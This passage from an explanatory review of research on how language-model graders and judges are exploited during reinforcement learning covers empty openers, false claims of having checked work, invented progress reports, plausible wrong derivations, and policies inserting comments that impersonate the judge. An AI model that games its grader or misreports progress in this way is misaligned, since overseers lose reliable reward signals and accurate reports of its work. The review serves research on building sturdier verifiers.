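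In another of the team's runs on DeepScaleR, with the discriminative verifier xVerify, GPT-4o accepted 43% of the policy's responses early on and 55% by the end. If honest attempts do about as well in the other runs, then by the takeover condition a symbol accepted 24% of the time isn't worth writing. But the same is true of a symbol accepted 30% of the time, so these averages would predict that both verifiers were safe.

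The average acceptance rate may understate how often the best string works, and a policy needs only one string that works. The chance of success also differs between questions, and GRPO compares responses only within a question. If the policy can't solve a question, answering with a symbol can't lower its reward. If the grader rejects the symbol, all eight rewards are zero and nothing changes, but if the grader accepts it, the symbol gets an advantage of +2.65. The fine-tuned verifier may have accepted one particular string more often than the average suggests, either overall or on hard questions, but Huang and colleagues don't report acceptance rates in that much detail.

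The result could also be luck. Each verifier appears to have had one run on each set of problems, and the experiment with ten seeds shows that the same set-up can collapse or survive depending on the seed. A verifier that fails a static test but gets through one training run may still fail with a different seed, a longer run or a stronger policy.

### What gives it away during a run?

Developers watch the training reward more closely than any other number, and it looks good throughout training. A sudden rise is a reason for suspicion, as in the run that diverged from GPT-4o's score at 450 iterations, but real progress also raises the reward.

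Response length is easy to monitor, and it would have revealed the collapse into "Thought Process:" immediately. It is less useful for detecting gibberish, which can be as long as a real solution. KL divergence doesn't depend on length, but it also grows in healthy runs, so the warning sign is a surge compared with earlier runs of the same kind. Neither measure would help much in a case like "Certainly!", where the policy keeps writing normal solutions but stops getting better at them.

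The most reliable signal is the score from a second grader that has no influence on the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting this score alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. A sample of 1,000 responses is enough to detect a gap like the one in the science run, which reached about 20 percentage points, because the standard error of an acceptance rate near 50% is then only 1.6 points.

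The second grader should not share the first one's weakness. GPT-4o detected the braces and gibberish, but with Zhao and colleagues' prompt it often accepted openers, so it could miss part of a policy's collapse into openers. Where answers are simple enough for rules to check, a program like math-verify is a useful addition. In a hybrid verifier, the developer can also track the share of accepted responses that the rules had rejected. If that share climbs quickly, someone should read a sample of those responses.

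Catching the problem early matters because occasional correct grading may not undo it. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this once every ten steps rescued most of the runs in which accuracy had merely stopped improving. In the run that collapsed, it only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect grader every second step to prevent it. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

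## Do graders credit displayed derivations and claims of having checked?

Graders give credit for signs of rigour, but some signs sway them much more than others. They change many verdicts when a response falsely claims that part of a task has succeeded, but few when it adds careful-sounding wording that makes no new claim. They also accept many derivations that contain a false step.

To measure this, researchers keep the correctness of a response fixed and change only the reasoning on display. Take the answer of $60.50 to Ali's problem, which is wrong. An experimenter could submit it once as it stands and once with a sentence claiming that the writer had checked it. Over many wrong responses, the effect of the added sentence is

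ΔFPR = (false positive rate with the sentence) − (false positive rate without it)

Some studies also report a *flip rate*, the share of correctly rejected responses that the grader accepts after the change. The flip rate can exaggerate the effect, because a grader whose verdicts vary from run to run would flip some of them even without the change. Random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out in ΔFPR.

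### A "wait" between two responses

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested judges that pick the better of two responses and noticed that DeepSeek models tend to favour the second one. On average across four datasets of human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 picked the human-preferred response 70% of the time when it came first and 81% when it came second. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3 (55% and 89%), while GPT-4o slightly favoured the first response (77% and 73%).

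Wang and colleagues suspected that these judges treat the first response as part of a line of reasoning and the second as its conclusion. To test this, they put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The DeepSeek judges then shifted towards the second response, which they call *superficial reflection bias*. They show the size of the effect only in a chart, and only for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar pattern even though it isn't a reasoning model, so training to reason can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that produces the bias.

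The phrase isn't part of either response, so a response might not gain by containing it. In ordinary reasoning text, what follows "wait" often corrects what came before, so a judge may read the second response as a correction of the first. The datasets record preferences, so we don't know whether the phrase would help a wrong answer to a math problem.

Wang and colleagues tested three mitigations: a prompt that warns against specific biases, five worked examples of unbiased judging, and an instruction for the grader to reflect on its own bias. They tested none of these on the "wait" phrase. The closest bias they did test was the preference for a position, where average accuracy on one preference dataset changed by between −5 and +4 points. Their largest average gain, 27 points, was for a different bias, in which the prompt claims that most people prefer the wrong answer.

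Reasoning before a verdict may still help against other biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a model's thinking mode made its verdicts more consistent under every bias tested, including response length and position. Those tests didn't include a reflection phrase, so they don't conflict with Wang and colleagues' result.

### Claims that someone has endorsed the answer

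Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, which people then checked. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive statement. One kind of statement claims that a mathematics expert has validated the solution. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for four of the judges, calculated from the published results.

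| Judge | Score for wrong solutions, nothing added | Expert validated it | Judge approved similar work before | Most people agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.1 | +4.6% | +4.9% | +0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.5 | +1.4% | +2.4% | +1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.4 | +0.9% | +4.0% | −0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | −1.0% | +1.7% | −4.5% |

These effects are small, the largest being an 8% rise, from 3.88 to 4.19, for GPT-3.5-turbo on one benchmark. The comparison is with the unmodified solution, so part of the change could come from adding any sentence at all. The scores in the first column look like a bigger problem than the effect of persuasion, although a solution with one arithmetic slip may deserve partial credit.

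A small effect can still matter in training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If seven wrong responses score 3.5 and an eighth scores 3.6 because of an added claim, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for being the only correct response. Real scores vary more, which would reduce this advantage.

Wang and colleagues found larger effects when they attached an authority's endorsement to a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on mathematics fell from 60% to 33%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91% on mathematics, but from 69% to 52% on history. One explanation is that a judge relies on an endorsement when it can't solve the question.

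### False reports of progress

*Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa et al., 2026) studied judges of web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. The judge sees the task, the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the reasoning the agent wrote at each step. The researchers had another model rewrite only the reasoning in 800 recorded attempts. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so the verdicts should not have changed.

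In one attempt, an agent was asked to find a hotel package starting on March 30 but clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked this as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to claim that it had selected March 30 and that the site had confirmed the date, the model changed its verdict to success.

Rewrites that invent progress had the largest effect of the five kinds tested, raising GPT-4o's false positive rate from 29% to about 56%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase. Rewrites that only made the agent sound more confident typically added 5 to 10 points. Rewrites that added reflective, step-by-step wording but no new claims had relatively little effect. These judges seem to respond more to what the reasoning asserts than to how careful it sounds.

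Misreading screenshots explains only part of the problem. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points with screenshots, and still raised it by 17.5 points when Khalifa and colleagues replaced the screenshots with written captions.

They also added a warning to the prompt that the agent's reasoning might be wrong or misleading:

| Judge | False positive rate, original reasoning | Increase from invented progress | Increase with the warning |
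| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |

Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, reduced flip rates by up to 30–40% in relative terms but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that these measures mostly make a judge stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress.

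GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 attempts as successes or failures. One person checked it on 50 tasks, and its labels matched all of theirs, but the sample is small.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested agents that wrote the misleading reasoning themselves. They ran two agents on 50 tasks and told one to use confident language and play down problems. Both succeeded about equally often, but the judges rated the confident agent much higher. Its judged success rate exceeded its true rate by 20 points with one judge and 23 with GPT-4o. The wording can't explain all of that excess, because GPT-4o accepts many failed attempts even when the reasoning is unaltered.

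### False steps in a derivation

A judge can check claims in a derivation without screenshots or outside sources. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions to competition problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one middle step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

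Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw the altered step and the steps before it, and had to say whether it followed from them. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to find the first bad step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects the altered step when asked about it | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
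| Rejects the original, correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Reports an error in the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Identifies the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reports an error in the original solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges did fairly well when asked about a single step. When asked about whole solutions, they reported an error in about nine out of ten altered solutions, but also in roughly half of the correct ones.

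Mittal and Arike also found that the altered steps o4-mini accepted contained more procedural words, such as "let", "substitute" and "cancel", than the ones it caught, and fewer mathematical objects, such as fractions and roots. The judge could be giving credit for procedural language, but the comparison rests on only about 36 accepted steps, and the researchers didn't test the same false step in both styles. Errors in steps with explicit numbers may also be easier to catch because the judge can redo the calculation. And a step that begins with "let" often states a choice instead of a claim, so the rewriting model may sometimes have failed to make it false.

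Judges also gave credit for derivations with much of the work missing. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the three judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, not from people.

Errors are harder to catch in the long solutions that reasoning models write. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines a metric that counts a correct answer only if a judge also accepts the reasoning behind it. The test used 720 solutions from five benchmarks, and the median length was at least 12,000 tokens on four of them. Changing one number in the middle of a solution did not significantly change any judge's acceptance rate on any benchmark. With 144 solutions per benchmark, the test could have missed a small drop, and some of the altered numbers may not have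 affected later steps. Even so, a judge that reliably checked each calculation should have rejected more of the altered solutions.

The same researchers also changed the final answer consistently. One judge, Qwen3.6, accepted 71% of wrong answers within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those more than double it. It seems to have checked whether the number was plausible more than whether the derivation was correct.

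### What does a judge need to see?

Some errors can't be detected from the response alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

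Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho made this comparison on seven public benchmarks. On one that tests whether statements agree with their sources, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The score averages accuracy on faulty and error-free statements, so guessing gives 50%. Every judge did much better with the source than any judge did without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

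A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge doesn't need the whole source. With only the most relevant 11%, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors. These measurements are more useful than the theory behind them, because Kumar and colleagues had committed to 83 predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set.

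The judges in *Gaming the Judge* accepted claims that contradicted the screenshots and list of actions they were given. A judge needs access to such evidence, but it also has to check the response's claims against it.

### When is crediting displayed work a mistake?

Displayed work is real evidence in ordinary samples. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agents' original reasoning lowered the judges' recall (by about 13 points for o4-mini) without substantially improving precision. The reasoning had helped judges recognise real successes, probably by explaining the purpose of the agents' actions.

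Bayes' rule shows how much credit a sign of rigour deserves. If D is the sign, such as a written check, then

odds of being correct after seeing D = odds before × P(D | correct) / P(D | wrong)

In a made-up example, suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and includes a check of its work in half of its correct responses but only a fifth of its wrong ones. A response with a check then has a 79% chance of being correct, up from 60%, so a judge with no other evidence should be more willing to accept it.

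Giving this credit is a mistake when the judge already has evidence that settles the question. If the reference answer is 71 and the response gives 60.50, or if a screenshot shows the wrong date, the judge should ignore any claim of having checked. It is also a mistake to credit steps that aren't there when the judge's task is to assess the reasoning itself.

The credit also stops being justified if the policy starts to include checks as often in wrong responses as in right ones. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the chance that a response with a check is correct falls back to 60%, but an unchanged judge will still give it extra credit. Training can cause this. It has already taught policies to make their errors more convincing to judges that have no reference answer, and it could also teach a policy to write favourable assessments of its own work.

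None of these studies trained a policy, so they show which signs a policy could exploit, but not how often it would. Training favours an empty opener only if it earns more reward than honest attempts, whereas it favours a claim of having checked if the claim raises acceptance at all, because a policy can easily add one to any attempt.

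## Why do graders without a reference answer accept convincing errors?

Without a reference answer, a grader has to either solve the problem itself or judge the response by how it looks. Language models often judge by appearance, even when told to solve the problem. They then accept wrong answers that look right, and a policy trained on their grades learns to write more such answers.

*Plausibility* is how correct a response looks, and *correctness* is whether its answer is right. The derivation that gives Ali $60.50 is plausible but incorrect. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found signs that judges of mathematical answers rely partly on plausibility. The judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong, and simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% of their decisions.

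### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou studied what training does to plausible errors. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5.
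3. The training program pairs an answer that passed with one to the same question that failed.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, makes the passing answer more likely relative to the failing one.

Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. A separate program checked the final answers to 1,319 test questions against an answer key. The judge never saw the key and training never used it, so the check shows whether the policy really improved.

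Zhou wanted there to be many wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the policy had to answer in a short fixed format with its thinking mode switched off. This kept its accuracy at about 21%.

If a is the policy's accuracy, t the judge's true positive rate and f its false positive rate, the share of answers that pass is

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong ones. Before training, this gives

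0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

About 72% of answers passed, and roughly 70% of those were wrong. Many of the pairs in step 3 must therefore have contained two wrong answers. Training on such a pair teaches the policy which wrong answer the judge prefers, but not how to solve the problem.

After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, while accuracy was still 20%. Three further checks help to explain the rise:

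- **The answers changed.** The judge might simply have become more lenient, since it was the model in training. But when Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers on a sample of 128 questions, its false positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%.
- **The judge's reward caused the change.** When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one percentage point.
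- **Padding wasn't the cause.** The wrong answers that passed became shorter, so neither extra length nor added reasoning markers can explain why they passed.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the rising pass rate, because the training run was probably too short to improve the policy's mathematics much under any reward. Even the exact-match reward raised accuracy by only 3 points.

### How large can the gap get?

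Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (f = t = 1), and it then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, the gap grew from 51 points to 73.5, close to the maximum of 79.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The experiments test something else, which is how close training brings a policy to the ceiling:

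| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, reasoning normally | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not given |

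When the policies were allowed to reason normally about grade-school mathematics, which is closer to how developers use these models, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. This is much less alarming than the headline figure, but the judge in the third row still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because the policy made few mistakes. The same judge could do much more harm on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

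The judge also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones during training. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The *Rate or Fate?* model predicts little lasting harm while this difference is above zero, but it doesn't account for a policy that reduces the difference as it learns.

### Would other judges catch the errors?

A policy might learn errors that fool only its own judge. Zhou tested this by showing the 4B policy's answers to other models that had played no part in the training:

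| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before. A panel of three models from different developers accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it accepted 55% of the wrong ones. These figures come from the seed with the smallest effect, and the panel averaged 65% over three seeds.

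According to Zhou, the judges tend to make the same mistakes because they all respond to plausibility. An invented example shows how this weakens a panel that accepts an answer only when all three of its judges do. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 80% of the convincing ones and 20% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, the panel would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the wrong answers. Because the judges all favor the convincing ones, it accepts 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, the panel accepts 0.8³, or 51%.

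Shared mistakes account for only part of the panel's failure in Zhou's data. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, while three independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have accepted 47%. The larger problem is that two of the three judges each accepted more than 90%, so nearly all the rejections came from Llama.

Using the panel's verdicts as the training reward didn't help either. During training, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change.

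### Solving the problem before judging

The judge's standard prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently when there was no answer key. Zhou tried a stronger prompt, telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. On the 128-question sample, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

A *commit-first* judge worked far better. It could still see the policy's answer, but before grading it had to write its own on a line beginning "My answer:". The policy's answer passed only if the two matched. This judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, or about one answer in this small sample. With a Llama judge, the rate was 3.5%.

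If the policy says that Ali has $60.50 and the judge has already committed to $71, the answer fails however convincing its derivation is. A wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes a mistake that leads to the same number. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, then

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often give different numbers.

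The judge that accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers far exceeded this limit, so it can't have been comparing them with a solution it had reached independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer *anchors* the judge, pulling its own working towards that answer. But the judge may not have worked out a solution at all. The standard prompt asks for a score first and an explanation last, all within 256 tokens. If the stronger prompt kept this format, the judge had to give its score before writing out a solution. The commit-first version makes the judge produce an answer and also takes the final decision away from it, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes.

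*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found earlier evidence of anchoring. GPT-4 could solve a mathematics problem when asked separately, but misjudged answers to it after seeing wrong ones. Even when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate prompt, then gave it that solution as a reference for grading.

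This suggests that hiding the policy's answer is safer than relying on the judge to ignore it. Zhou also tested this on all 1,319 test questions. A judge that saw the policy's answer only at the comparison accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou trained a policy on these verdicts, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across the audits. The method prevented the false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

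### When committing first fails

A judge that commits to an answer first grades against its own solution, so its grades are only as reliable as its solutions. In Zhou's main experiment, those solutions were usually right because the judge could reason and the policy could not. The same 4B model got 21% of the problems right as policy and 93% as judge. If both reasoned normally, the model would probably repeat many of its mistakes as judge, and s would be low on the problems where a good judge is needed. Zhou notes that the method relies on the policy and the judge making largely independent errors.

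Harder problems show what happens when the judge can't solve them. Zhou had a 1.7B model, reasoning normally, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. A judge chose one program per problem, and hidden unit tests checked whether it worked. No model was trained, but choosing from more programs has an effect similar to training because it gives the judge more chances to find one it rates highly. With the 1.7B model as its own judge, the gap grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

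Making the 1.7B judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8B judge, the same change lowered the gap from 38 to 23 points. Programs are also harder to compare than numbers. Two correct programs may look completely different, so the judge has to decide whether its solution and the policy's are equivalent, and plausibility can influence that decision too.

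The method is even harder to apply when there is no single correct answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that Gemma-4 4B became more decisive but also more pliable after training on its own verdicts about its moral arguments. A judge could write its own argument first, but a different argument from the policy might be just as good. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a list of criteria for such tasks, but leaves this to future work.

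### Do other experiments find the same thing?

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. The pass rate rose again while accuracy stayed flat in three of five seeds, but it did not rise in the other two. In those three runs the outputs became longer, unlike Qwen's accepted errors, so length may be part of why some models accept errors.

A closer test of whether Zhou's result depends on suppressed reasoning comes from Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, who trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO. The policies wrote out their reasoning, and the judges were separate models that didn't change during training. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, including these:

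| Policy | Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, and no combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. The 1.5B policy gained 5 points when its rewards were based on the correct answers, so the judges' rewards seem to have held it back. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even with rewards based on the correct answers, but it didn't fall to 9%.

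In one of Wang's examples, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Of 220 accepted answers the study examined, 127 first went wrong by setting the problem up incorrectly, 54 by an arithmetic slip and 28 by misreading the question. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected.

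Wang found less evidence of a blind spot shared by all judges. Answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B fooled a Llama judge barely more than ordinary wrong answers did, although answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges partly transferred. The study is an October 2026 preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking all the numbers.

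The best evidence on larger models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model reasoned normally before writing the solution that the judge saw. Its accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66% and climbed to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training with rewards based on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77%.

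Training a model with a judge that has no reference answer can improve the model before it learns to exploit the judge. Stopping when the model's accuracy peaks would avoid most of the damage, but finding that peak requires the correct answers that such judges are meant to replace.

Some of the exploits in this experiment were surface tricks. The policy used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its responses contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The same kind of reward can therefore produce both empty displays like these and convincing errors like the clean, short ones in Zhou's experiment.

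Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem with *debate*, in which the policy also learns to criticise solutions and, as critic, earns more reward when the judge rejects them. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near its peak for much longer. The critic needed a 150-word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge.

### People accept convincing errors too

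Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a model of human judgement predicts people will approve of. People then had 3 minutes to assess the response to each question about a long story and 10 minutes to assess each program.

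| Task and reward | Wrong responses people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong responses misled people far less often.

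In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiments. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The training program also cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the policy didn't have the information needed to answer. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of a realistic design, but their paper doesn't mention this limit.

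Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model and written reasoning with the stories cut again, so the missing information can't be the only cause of the original result. Accuracy in that test stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the same kind of cut affected about a third of the problems.

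## Does a larger grader, or one that reasons before deciding, resist?

Neither using a larger grader nor having it reason first works reliably. Some larger graders accept more empty responses than smaller ones, and asking a grader to reason before its verdict helps some models and harms others. In one large training experiment, graders that reasoned withstood the usual kind of exploitation, but the models trained against them learned another exploit that also worked on stronger graders.

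### Larger graders

Zhao and colleagues gave their ten empty responses to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They chart the results for all seven sizes and give exact averages for two.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Empty responses accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | fewest | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.5B | many | 0.83 | 84% |
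| 3B | many | 0.81 | 88% |
| 7B | 12.6% | 0.85 | 89% |
| 14B | few | 0.92 | 92% |
| 32B | many | 0.90 | 93% |
| 72B | 66.8% | 0.89 | 94% |

The smallest model's verdicts on real responses are barely better than guesses, so it isn't a safe choice. A grader that rejected every response would avoid accepting empty ones, but it would also fail to reward correct work. Accuracy on VerifyBench rises with each increase in model size, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the 72B model, which accepts two thirds of the empty responses.

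Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized graders. That advice fits Qwen2.5 but not LLaMA3, where the 8B model accepted 77% of the empty responses and the 70B model accepted 81%.

They offer a hypothesis for the shape of the Qwen curve, in which the models grade in different ways:

- The 0.5B model compares surface text and answers NO whenever the response and the reference obviously differ.
- The 1.5B and 3B models notice loose similarities in meaning but can't check details, so they answer YES too often.
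- The 7B and 14B models can compare answers precisely and remain cautious.
- The 32B and 72B models tend to solve the question themselves and ignore the response.

Only this last idea, self-solving, has been tested, in the experiment that removed the question from the prompt. Without the question, the 72B model was no longer worse than the 7B model on mathematics, so self-solving could explain the effect of size there. It can't explain the effect on NaturalReasoning, where the 72B model was still far worse.

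The 13 kinds of bad response that Huang and colleagues tested give a different curve for the same family:

| Share accepted (%) | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 13 kinds | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Worst kind | 12.5 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Here the average falls as the graders get larger. These graders probably didn't see the question. If so, they had no problem to solve, and the self-solving hypothesis would predict no rise at 32B and 72B.

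Larger graders do hardly better against the kind of response that fools them most often, and that kind differs by model size. The 32B model accepted 16.6% of responses that asserted the answer was right and gave an empty justification, such as a claim to have checked it step by step. The 14B and 72B models accepted none of these, but the 72B model was vulnerable to text that imitated a system message. Because the worst kind matters most in training, the lower average acceptance rate gives limited protection.

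### Asking for reasoning and taking a vote

Earlier work found that graders without a reference answer become more accurate when they reason first and vote over several attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested this on graders that were given a reference answer. They prompted the grader to explain its comparison step by step before answering YES or NO, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. The table compares this with a single direct verdict. Some of the LLaMA3 averages are calculated from the published rates for each response.

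| False positive rate (%), direct → reasoning and vote | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 12.8 → 87.6 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 83.4 → 96.7 |
| MATH | 22.1 → 51.6 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 87.7 → 82.8 |
| AIME | 3.9 → 4.2 | 54.0 → 38.1 | 82.0 → 7.9 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0 → 34.6 | 51.4 → 5.3 | 55.0 → 30.8 | 66.2 → 43.4 |
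| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 → 23.9 | 62.3 → 34.5 | 83.0 → 48.4 | 76.6 → 66.8 |
| All five sets | 12.6 → 40.4 | 66.8 → 50.9 | 76.9 → 41.5 | 80.6 → 69.4 |

Three of the four graders improved on average, but none became safe to train against. The 7B Qwen model had been by far the best of the four, but it went from accepting one empty response in eight to two in five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the model and the subject.

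In the mathematical rows, all four graders fail most on grade-school problems and least on olympiad problems when they reason. When LLaMA3-70B answered directly, its failure rates were slightly higher on the harder sets, which was the main evidence against the self-solving hypothesis.

Self-solving would produce this pattern if writing out its reasoning lets the grader work on the problem. The grader would usually reach the reference answer on an easy problem and report a match, whatever response it was grading, but it would reach that answer less often on an olympiad problem. This is an inference from the rates, and confirming it would require reading the graders' reasoning.

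Voting can't correct a mistake that the grader usually makes. If it accepts a particular empty response with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a majority of five accepts it with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

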